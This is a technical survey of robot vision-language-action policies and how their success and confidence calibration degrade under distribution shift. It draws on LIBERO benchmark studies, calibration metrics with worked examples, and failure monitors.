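# Why robot foundation policies fail silently out of distribution

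## How robot foundation policies act, and what calibrated confidence would mean

A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that controls a robot directly. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put carrot on plate" and outputs the arm's next movement. Most current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and training it further to output movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" along with the Google DeepMind model of the same name as the paper. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the current wave of robotics companies back to that model.

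These policies perform well in conditions that resemble their training data and often much worse elsewhere. This is a safety problem because the arm may keep moving just as smoothly after the task has already failed, so the person in charge gets no cue to step in. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether a policy's outputs or internal states can be used to warn of failure. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe their study, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, as the first of its kind. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from one family of simulated household tasks, LIBERO.

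### One control step

OpenVLA, an open-source policy with seven billion parameters, is a convenient example because many later experiments use it. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), each step begins with one 224-by-224-pixel camera image and the text of the instruction. Two vision encoders turn patches of the image into lists of numbers. A small projector network converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the image and instruction as a single sequence. It outputs seven symbols. Three specify how far the gripper should move, three specify how it should rotate, and one specifies how far it should open. The robot makes that small movement and the camera takes a new image. This cycle repeats about six times a second on a single high-end graphics card, and a simple task can take dozens of cycles.

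Each of the seven symbols is an action token, which stands for a range of values of one movement coordinate. OpenVLA's developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each coordinate in the training data into 256 equal bins, and gave each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. If those percentiles were 2 cm backward and 2 cm forward (invented figures), each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. A language model computes a probability for every candidate word before it outputs one, and OpenVLA does the same for every bin. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the selected tokens into one number between 0 and 1. This number is a native confidence, meaning a score computed from the policy's own action probabilities, with no added predictor.

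Other policies do not use bins. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching, which generates continuous actions by moving random noise step by step along a learned velocity field. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that turns noise into a chunk of 50 consecutive movements in ten such steps and can run the robot at up to 50 movements a second. The output is a trajectory with no probability attached. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore lists token-based confidence methods as unavailable for π0.5, a later model in the same series.

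Both designs learn mainly by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. The demonstrations come from people who steer robots by remote control. For RT-2, Lee reports, Google bought 13 robots and had workers perform kitchen tasks with them more than 130,000 times over 17 months. In a simplified form of the objective that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, write down, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

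$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(o),a)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is what the robot observed (with its instruction), $a$ is what the human operator did next, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. Success does not appear in the formula. OpenVLA's developers ran through their 970,000 demonstrations 27 times, and found that real-robot performance kept rising until the model reproduced over 95% of the recorded action tokens.

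RT-2's output format includes an eighth symbol, which ends the episode and should mark successful completion, but no symbol for "this is going wrong". During robot control, RT-2 can output only valid action tokens, so it can't write a warning, although it can write sentences about pictures in its other mode. OpenVLA outputs only seven numbers and has no symbol for ending an episode. Any warning therefore has to come from the probabilities behind the commands, the network's internal activity, or a separate monitor.

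### Distribution shift and silent failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is used and those in its training data, and inputs affected by it are out of distribution. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort such differences by how they change a base task, "put carrot on plate". Moving the camera changes only the picture. Rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" changes the words but not the picture or the correct movement. Swapping the carrot for a zucchini changes the picture, the words and the grip the robot needs. They start from a base task because modern training sets are so large and mixed that it is hard to say how much a new task differs from everything in them.

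Their taxonomy also includes changes that a camera cannot detect, such as a heavier object or a more slippery table. The image and instruction stay the same, but the correct movement changes. A confidence score that depends only on the first image and the instruction therefore cannot reflect such a change, however good the method. A score that also used later images could at best react once something had visibly slipped.

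The idea that learned systems fail without warning is older than VLAs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that safety checks built on trained components "may fail silently and unpredictably" when real data differ enough from the training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasted learned systems with well-designed software, which one might hope would raise a warning when given unexpected inputs. For robots, the unit of analysis is the rollout, which is one attempt at a task from start to success or failure. A silent failure is a failed rollout during which no signal available to the operator indicated that failure was likely.

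*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a typical candidate for silent failure, in which the gripper misses a black bowl and the arm then follows its usual path to the plate, carrying nothing. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle normally stands.

Scenes like these suggest a silent failure, but a video cannot show whether the failure was silent. The token probabilities may have collapsed when the gripper closed on air, with nobody recording them, or they may have stayed high throughout. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the policy's confidence, and interpreting that measurement requires a standard for what the confidence should have been.

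### Calibration and how to measure it

That standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probability of success and observed frequency of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with image classifiers: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Zollo and Zemel carry the definition over to robots. Let $C$ be the confidence and let $Y$ be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. Perfect calibration means

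$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This definition applies to groups of rollouts, so a single failure at 0.95 does not show that the score is miscalibrated. The probability also depends on the range of conditions considered. A score can be perfectly calibrated in the kitchen where its developers tuned it but far off in the kitchen next door. The standard correction methods have the same weakness, since Guo and colleagues assume, for all the methods they review, that the data for fitting the correction and the data for testing it come from the same distribution.

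One also has to decide when to read the score. Zollo and Zemel mostly read it before the first movement, reasoning that a warning is most useful before the robot has touched anything.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the definition into a number. Few rollouts share exactly the same confidence, so one sorts all $N$ of them into $M$ bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$, one compares the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of successes, $\text{acc}(B_m)$:

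$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

An ECE of zero is ideal, but the estimate is noisy. Zollo and Zemel use 500 rollouts and 12 bins of equal size, or about 42 rollouts per bin. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, chance alone shifts the success rate in each bin by nearly 0.04 on average. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore have a measured ECE of roughly 0.04 in the plain version of the formula, so small differences between published values deserve little weight.

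The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ of each rollout:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) compares the same two quantities on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL, and stating the true probability of success gives the best average score on either. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A failure at confidence 0.88 adds 0.77 to the Brier sum and 2.12 to the NLL sum. At confidence 0.999, the Brier penalty is almost 1, its maximum, while the NLL penalty is 6.9 and has no upper limit. A few very confident failures can therefore dominate the NLL.

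Failure AUROC asks something else: do failed rollouts get lower confidence than successful ones? Pick one failed and one successful rollout at random and call their confidences $C_{\text{fail}}$ and $C_{\text{succ}}$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C_{\text{fail}}<C_{\text{succ}})+\tfrac12 P(C_{\text{fail}}=C_{\text{succ}}).$$

The name refers to the area under a curve that plots detected failures against false alarms, but the measure is easier to work with as a probability, an interpretation that *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) also gives. Counting ties as one half follows the convention in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a medical-imaging study of the same problem of trusting a classifier outside the setting it was trained in. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the score carries no information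 about which rollouts fail.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a robot makes 100 attempts in its familiar kitchen, each with a confidence of 0.90, and succeeds in 85. After somebody moves the camera, it makes another 100 attempts, each with a confidence of 0.88, and succeeds in 20.

In the familiar kitchen the gap between confidence and success is 0.05. After the camera moves it is 0.68. Each condition supplies half of the rollouts, so

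$$\text{ECE} = 0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.68 = 0.365,$$

or about 0.37, which is dreadful.

For the AUROC, count pairs. There are 95 failures and 105 successes, which makes 9,975 pairs. In 6,800 of them a failure from the shifted condition (80 of these) meets a success from the familiar one (85 of these), and the failure has the lower confidence, as it should. Another 2,875 pairs come from within one condition and are ties. In the last 300, a familiar failure at 0.90 meets a shifted success at 0.88, and the order is wrong. The result is

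$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6800+0.5\times2875}{9975}\approx0.83,$$

which many authors would call good.

Replacing the robot's score with a constant 0.525, the overall success rate (105 out of 200), gives an ECE of exactly 0. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A third option is to keep the robot's score but relabel it afterwards, so that 0.90 becomes 0.85 and 0.88 becomes 0.20.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Failure AUROC |
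|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own: 0.90 familiar, 0.88 shifted | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Constant 0.525 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Relabelled: 0.85 familiar, 0.20 shifted | 0 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. The constant is calibrated but can't rank rollouts, while the robot's own score ranks them but is poorly calibrated. Brier score and NLL combine the two properties, and here both give the constant a better result than the robot's own score, even though the constant is useless for telling rollouts apart. Relabelling fixes the calibration of the robot's score without changing its AUROC, because the rollouts stay in the same order.

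The example suggests that calibration matters even when the ranking is good. An alarm set to sound when confidence fell below 0.5 would have missed all 80 failures after the camera moved. A threshold of 0.89 would have caught them all, with 20 false alarms, but an operator would know to choose it only after seeing the robot fail under the new camera. The relabelling also depends on having seen those failures. Moreover, the AUROC of 0.83 comes entirely from distinguishing the two kitchen setups. Within each setup, all the confidences are identical, so the AUROC is 0.5.

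Studies often report only one of the two properties. Zollo and Zemel evaluate their methods with ECE, Brier score and NLL. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, lead with AUROC, but they compute it over moments inside failed episodes, so the pairs it compares differ from those described above. They also count warnings in undisturbed episodes, a check more authors could copy, and found that a monitor with a very high AUROC still raised more than three per episode. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticised research on image classifiers for conflating the evaluation of failure detection and calibration without stating the purpose. Which property matters depends on that purpose. A supervisor who can inspect the riskiest tenth of a robot's jobs needs the jobs ranked correctly by risk, while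 a robot that must decide alone whether a 5% chance of breaking a glass is acceptable needs that probability to be accurate.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Low confidence can reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks as more is added, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation inherent in the task or the demonstrations and remains however much data is added. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin flip, which nobody can predict better than chance. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who knows no Swahili guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may be just as unsure, but could look the word up in a dictionary.

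*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to robots. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. If every demonstration shows a mug from the front and the camera is now at the side, the data barely constrain how the gripper should approach, and a few dozen demonstrations from the new angle would help. If half the human operators steered round a bottle on the left and half on the right, the uncertainty about which side to take is aleatoric, and a thousand more demonstrations would not change the split.

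Action probabilities are a poor proxy for the chance of success, as the bottle example shows. A policy that has learned both routes correctly should give each a probability of about one half, so its native confidence is low even though either route would succeed. In the mug case, the policy might instead put nearly all its probability on one mistaken approach. Keller and colleagues argue that confidence scores from a single model cannot, by design, capture uncertainty about the function it has learned. Such scores may still correlate with how well the training data cover a situation, but they are not guaranteed to.

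Which of the two kinds of uncertainty a robot faces also depends on its sensors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap until the learner receives one more measurement, which separates them cleanly. Similarly, the weight of a closed carton is a matter of chance for a robot with only cameras, because more pictures won't reveal it. With a force sensor in its wrist, the robot could learn the weight.

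### LIBERO and its altered versions

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how robots keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It contains 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by remote control. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object the robot must move (Object), or what it must do with them (Goal). The remaining 100 tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and ten long ones among them form a separate suite, which later authors call LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The simulator checks whether the goal holds, for instance whether the bowl is on the plate, so a rollout needs no human judge.

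Calibration research needs many rollouts, which are practical to run in LIBERO because it is a simulation. Zollo and Zemel run each of the ten tasks in a suite from 50 starting arrangements, for 500 rollouts per suite. They judge that running enough trials on a real robot to study ECE would be prohibitively expensive. They also chose LIBERO because it is the only benchmark for which many independently developed VLAs, already trained on its tasks, are publicly available.

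Standard LIBERO tests policies under conditions that hardly differ from training. Zhou and colleagues point out that the instruction, objects, background and goal are all the same, and that only the starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. The benchmark therefore measures confidence under familiar conditions and provides little evidence about confidence under distribution shift.

Two altered versions of LIBERO from October 2025 fill that gap. *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou and colleagues, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues, varies seven factors one at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background textures and image noise. Policies that succeed in over 90% of standard rollouts do far worse on both, with success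 rates close to zero in some conditions. Both benchmarks score success, so measuring how a policy's confidence responds to the same changes takes a separate experiment.

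## Behavioural tests: what policies do when the scene, the camera or the wording changes

Since October 2025, developers have come close to solving LIBERO-Plus, but most policies still fail the hardest parts of LIBERO-PRO. The two benchmarks change different things, so comparing their results helps explain how policies fail.

### Success rates by kind of change

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four standard suites. Under its protocol, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, a policy trains only on the ordinary demonstrations and then attempts each altered version once. Each of the seven kinds of change has more than 1,000 versions, so chance shifts its success rate by only a percentage point or two.

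In November 2026, Liang, Luo and colleagues presented *CogACT2*, a Microsoft policy with 2.4 billion parameters, and compared it with many other recent policies on both benchmarks. The table shows their success rates, in percent, for CogACT2 and π0.5, alongside those Fei and colleagues measured for the older OpenVLA.

| Benchmark | What changes | OpenVLA | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | Almost nothing | 76.5 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
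| LIBERO-Plus | Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 78.4 | 91.1 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 73.6 | 93.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Wording | 26.8 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Lighting | 4.4 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Background textures | 25.3 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Image noise | 19.3 | 89.0 | 95.9 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Object layout | 31.6 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects' appearance | – | 85.4 | 87.7 |
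| LIBERO-PRO | Wording | – | 95.5 | 98.9 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects' positions | – | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| LIBERO-PRO | The task itself | – | 25.3 | 33.5 |

OpenVLA almost never succeeds once the camera has moved. Later versions do better, partly because of a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view stays much the same when the outside camera moves. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, a revised OpenVLA with a wrist camera, succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with a new viewpoint, compared with 16.8% for a version without it.

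CogACT2 now loses less than ten points to any change in LIBERO-Plus, but on LIBERO-PRO it fails in about two thirds of rollouts when the objects have changed places or the robot is told to do something new. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain the difference by whether a change alters the movement that the task requires. The demonstrated movement still works on a repainted bowl, but it picks up the wrong thing if the bowl has traded places with another object.

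Current policies can make some adjustments to their movements. When Chen, Hou and colleagues moved the target object by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the target with another object in the scene, π0.5 acted correctly in only 3 of 30.

Older LIBERO-PRO scores may be misleading. Chen, Hou and colleagues point out that the benchmark's released code gave the policy the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would therefore fail nearly every changed task, and the wording condition would contain no new wording. This fault may explain why an earlier set of figures, reproduced in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), gives π0.5 a score of 1 or 2% on changed tasks. After fixing the code, Chen, Hou and colleagues measured between 11% and 53%, depending on the suite. Their average is close to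 the figure in the table, so π0.5 can sometimes switch tasks, but not reliably.

The altered tasks are feasible. A scripted controller with access to the exact object positions completed 90 of 100 changed tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a learned policy that computes its movements from a list of detected objects and their positions. It averaged 55% success across position and task changes. Shuffling the positions in the list reduced its success on the Object suite from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is good evidence that it uses the list rather than replaying a stored movement.

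Neither benchmark covers faults in the robot's own sensing and control. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers them by testing seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the image reduced success the most on average, to about a third of the normal rate. Errors in the robot's reading of its own gripper position reduced it to 39% of the normal rate, although the picture and the instruction were unchanged.

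The disturbances also affect policies very differently. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur but 0.5% under strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at every blur strength. An average robustness score would therefore be a poor guide for someone whose robot has one particular problem, such as a shaky camera.

### Memorised movements

A failing policy usually looks competent. Chen, Hou and colleagues asked π0.5 to put a plate on a cabinet in a scene where the demonstrations had used a bowl. The arm cleanly grasped the bowl instead and put it on the cabinet.

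To measure how common this is, they altered the instruction or the scene in 381 rollouts, and a person labelled what the arm did in each video. The arm followed a behaviour familiar from the demonstrations in 69% of rollouts. This was the original task in 52%, a different demonstrated task in 15%, and a combination of pieces from several tasks in a few. The arm did roughly what the change required in 27% of rollouts, and its movement became incoherent in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first on the main distinction in 91%. GR00T-N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, followed familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests.

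The exact percentages depend on the choice of changes. For example, the familiar behaviour could still succeed in two of the groups, and excluding them raises π0.5's share to 87%. The low rate of visible collapse matters more to an operator, who would have to compare the robot's movement with the instruction to notice anything wrong.

The camera guides these movements, but the choice of object comes from the demonstrations. Chen, Hou and colleagues swapped the named object with another one and then shifted the replacement by 10 cm. In all nine rollouts, the arm went for the replacement and tracked it to its new position. Older policies seem cruder. Zhou and colleagues report that the gripper headed for an object's usual location even when the object had moved only slightly, and that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond a certain displacement. π0.5 coped with about twice that distance.

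Experiments on the networks' internals support the same conclusion. Chen, Hou and colleagues ran π0.5 on one task but replaced the internal state that its action component reads with the state from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls, though it never completed the other task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar effect in five VLAs, where activity transplanted from another task steered the arm toward positions from that task.

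The training data are a plausible cause. LIBERO's 50 demonstrations for an instruction follow nearly the same path, so a policy that chooses the path from the instruction alone fits them about as well as one that locates the object. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two policies. Chen, Hou and colleagues added mirrored and shifted scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement. In a controlled comparison, this raised π0.5's success rate with swapped positions from 36% to 59%.

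### Whether the instruction matters

Several early tests suggested that policies barely use the instruction. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction and saw little change in the Object suite. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the model still tended to fetch the soup. They concluded that it behaves more like a vision-action model, mostly ignoring language.

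How much a policy's success depends on the instruction varies with the model and the task suite. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene and measured how much of their normal success disappeared. OpenVLA lost nearly all of it in every suite, so its success does depend on the words. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depend on them fully in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In the other suites, the arrangement of objects usually identifies the task, so a policy can score well without using the instruction.

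A policy that scores high when instructions are reworded may therefore understand many phrasings, or it may make the same movement whatever the instruction is.

### One changed word

A policy that does depend on its instruction can be too sensitive to the exact wording. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for pairs of phrasings that differ by a single edit and have very different success rates. π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. In another case, writing "pepsi" without the capital letter raised the success rate by 44 points.

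The effects do not follow a simple pattern. Calling an eggplant purple raised π0's success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. Watts and Cui acknowledge that they compared 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 would differ significantly by chance alone. Some of the smaller effects may be noise, but a gap of 98 points, with 50 rollouts for each phrase, is too large to be.

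π0.5 was most sensitive to wording on familiar tasks, meaning those from its final round of training. On these tasks, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success on familiar tasks from 97% to 47%. It made no measurable difference on unfamiliar tasks, where success was around 50% with any wording. Training seems to have made good performance depend on particular phrases.

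Watts and Cui then tried rewriting the instructions without changing the policy. They tested many phrasings in simulation and had a large language model condense the results into ten to twenty rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". A language model then uses these rules to rewrite each instruction once, before the arm moves. On familiar LIBERO tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8%, removing about two thirds of the failures. The largest gain came from changing "hot plate" and its synonyms back to "stove", which raised success by 45 percentage points on the few test phrases that contained them.

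The rules made no difference on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks. On twelve held-out tasks in another simulator, they raised π0's success rate by 16 to 27% in relative terms, but from a baseline of about 25%, so π0 still failed roughly seven attempts in ten. Watts and Cui tested the rules only in simulation.

A single paraphrase cut OpenVLA's success rate in the Spatial suite from 85.6% to 47.6%. Li, Tan and colleagues tried a remedy that works for language models, a kind of majority vote across several phrasings. At each step, they queried the policy with four phrasings of the instruction and executed the action closest to the other three actions. Success recovered to 68.8%, but only because one of the four phrasings was the original training instruction. With three paraphrases and no original, as would be the case for a real user, it reached 53.2%.

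Voting helps when errors are independent and cancel out, but the unfamiliar phrasings here share a bias that voting doesn't remove. Additional training on paraphrased instructions worked much better. Afterwards, a paraphrase no longer reduced success, while the same amount of extra training on the original wording left a loss of 32 points. One of the study's authors judged that about a third of the paraphrases changed the task, which is a weakness, but the losses were similar when the team counted only the remaining paraphrases.

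Policies also differ in which wording changes make them fail. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026), renaming the object greatly reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and the smaller SmolVLA, while π0.5 stayed within five points of its usual rate. That result alone might have suggested, wrongly, that π0.5 would cope with "hot plate".

### Physical robots and published success rates

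Much less evidence comes from physical robots, but it suggests that the position failures also occur outside simulation. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations with a UR5e, a common industrial arm, and tested it with objects in positions absent from the demonstrations. It succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. When trained instead on 400 demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

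In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) trained π0 on 100 demonstrations of six tasks and tested it on a similar arm. They also tested two of the tasks under altered conditions. The policy's success rates on these two were 50% and 47% in the original setup, and between 40% and 47% with new lighting, a shifted camera or clutter. With 30 attempts per condition, the drop amounts to one or two attempts, which is too few to show that the changes did any harm. The clearer problem is that the policy failed about half the time in the original setup.

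The first of SentryVLA's two parts is meant to improve the robot's actions. It samples ten candidate movements from π0, predicts how far each one deviates from what a human demonstrator would do, and executes the one with the smallest predicted deviation. This raised success to between 63% and 70% across all conditions.

Developers mostly publish their results as success rates too. Liang and colleagues give more detail than many, listing CogACT2's results for each of 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. After training only in tidy scenes, CogACT2 lifted a pot in 100% of tidy test scenes but in 43% of scenes with random clutter, lighting and table height. It hung up a mug in only 39% of tidy scenes. Training on randomised scenes as well brought the success rate on the pot task back to 100%.

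A buyer could learn from such a list which jobs to avoid, but could not tell from the 43% whether the failed attempts came with any warning. A policy can also succeed while moving poorly, so *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines the movement in successful rollouts for deterioration that the success rate may hide.

Lyu and colleagues asked a robot running π0 to move a bottle of wipes near a red cup, but placed the target object beyond the arm's reach. In all 20 attempts, the policy kept driving the arm outward, without warning the operator, until the robot's built-in safety system triggered a protective stop.

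They then repeated the experiment with SentryVLA's second part, a monitor that reads π0's internal activity just before it produces an action. The monitor measures how far this activity is from its normal operating range and pauses the arm when the distance passes a threshold. It paused the arm in 16 of 20 attempts before the safety system had to intervene, so the policy's internal activity had changed detectably in most of these attempts. Without the monitor, nothing was reading this activity, so the failures were silent and the arm continued to the limit every time.

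The 16 out of 20 result comes from one robot doing one task in an unusually extreme situation, so it may not carry over to ordinary mistakes. In 600 simulated rollouts from the LIBERO-Object suite, the same kind of monitor flagged 156 of 259 failures, missed the other 103, and flagged only 3 of 341 successes. A success rate doesn't distinguish failures where the policy's internal signals changed from those where they didn't.

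## Measured calibration on familiar tasks

To judge whether a policy's confidence drops when the camera moves, one needs to know how closely that confidence matches the success rate when nothing has changed. Zollo and Zemel measured this for four policies in simulation. Confidence was close to the success rate on some tasks but far too high or far too low on others.

### Twenty-two combinations of policies and tasks

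The four policies, OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, all select discrete tokens, so each selection has a probability, but their tokens represent different things. OpenVLA and MolmoAct use separate tokens for each movement coordinate. UniVLA selects four tokens from a set of 16, and a decoder combines them into a movement. NORA's tokens encode a compressed chunk of several movements. For each policy, the native confidence is the average probability of the selected tokens, read before the first movement.

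They tested all four policies on four LIBERO suites, which makes 16 combinations. They also tested OpenVLA compressed to 8-bit and 4-bit precision on three suites each, bringing the total to 22. At 500 rollouts per combination, the study covers 11,000. The table shows the ECE for the uncompressed policies, with the success rate in brackets.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
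| OpenVLA | 0.088 (82.8%) | 0.060 (88.0%) | 0.151 (75.8%) | 0.381 (53.2%) |
| MolmoAct | 0.113 (86.0%) | 0.046 (93.6%) | 0.129 (84.6%) | 0.175 (77.2%) |
| UniVLA | 0.162 (97.2%) | 0.082 (96.2%) | 0.116 (95.8%) | 0.134 (93.2%) |
| NORA | 0.099 (89.4%) | 0.210 (96.0%) | 0.065 (88.0%) | 0.184 (67.4%) |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tend to be better calibrated on the suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no such pattern, and NORA's ECE is worst on the suite where it succeeds most often. Zollo and Zemel suggest that these two policies' compressed action formats may be the cause.

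UniVLA's ECE of 0.162 on the Spatial suite must come mostly from underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a policy that succeeds in 97.2% of rollouts can be overconfident by at most 0.028 on average. At least 0.134 of the ECE must therefore come from bins where confidence was below the success rate. An operator who trusted these confidence scores would call for help with many tasks that the robot was about to complete.

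OpenVLA seems to err in the other direction, toward overconfidence. Zollo and Zemel also tried combining the token probabilities with a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary average. This lowered OpenVLA's ECE, averaged over the four suites, from 0.170 to 0.160 and raised UniVLA's from 0.123 to 0.144, as expected if OpenVLA's scores are mostly too high and UniVLA's mostly too low. If OpenVLA was overconfident in every bin on LIBERO-10, its average confidence there was about 0.91. Its average confidence on the Object suite can't have been above 0.94, so it would have been at most about three percentage points higher than on LIBERO-10, although the success rates on the two suites differ by 35 points.

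The rule for combining token probabilities strongly affected calibration, and no rule was best for every policy. Taking the lowest token probability gave MolmoAct its best ECE (0.083, compared with 0.116 for the average) but raised UniVLA's to 0.336. Taking the highest reduced UniVLA's ECE to 0.049 but more than doubled its NLL. UniVLA fails in 4.4% of rollouts, so a score that was always close to 1 would achieve about the same ECE.

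Developers had fine-tuned each policy on LIBERO tasks before the test. Zollo and Zemel describe their setting as simulated and mostly in distribution, and they write that the results should not be taken as evidence that the policies are safe or trustworthy in real use. The study is a baseline for experiments on distribution shift.

### Comparison with a constant

A suite's ECE depends on both whether the average confidence matches the success rate and whether confidence varies sensibly from one rollout to the next. To separate these, Zollo and Zemel replaced every confidence in a suite with the suite's average, $\bar c$. This removes all variation between rollouts but keeps any general over- or underconfidence. The resulting ECE is the gap between $\bar c$ and the success rate.

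Splitting the rollouts into bins can raise the plain ECE above this gap but never lower it, so ECE can't show whether the variation was useful. The Brier score can. With $c$ for the original confidence and $Y$ for the outcome,

$$\text{Brier}(c)-\text{Brier}(\bar c)=\operatorname{Var}(c)-2\operatorname{Cov}(c,Y).$$

The original scores beat the constant only if they rise and fall with success strongly enough to offset their spread. Zollo and Zemel found that the differences in Brier score were generally small, while those in NLL were larger in several settings. They conclude that the match between average confidence and success rate explains only part of the pattern across suites.

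A harder test compares these scores with that of a constant prediction equal to the actual success rate $s$, which has a Brier score of $s(1-s)$. For OpenVLA on the Object suite, the constant scores $0.88\times0.12=0.106$ and the native confidence scores 0.108. On LIBERO-10, the constant scores 0.249 and the native confidence scores 0.398. The same calculation on the published results gives the constant a lower, and so better, score in all 22 combinations. Some of the margins are tiny, and the comparison somewhat favors the constant because it uses a success rate that is known only afterwards.

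A poor Brier score does not rule out a good ranking. Zollo and Zemel did not report AUROC, but *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) did for similar scores. It compared rollouts only up to the length of the shortest one for each task, so that a rollout's length could not indicate failure. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the average token probability had a failure AUROC of 0.47 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. It did no better on 532 rollouts from a physical WidowX arm.

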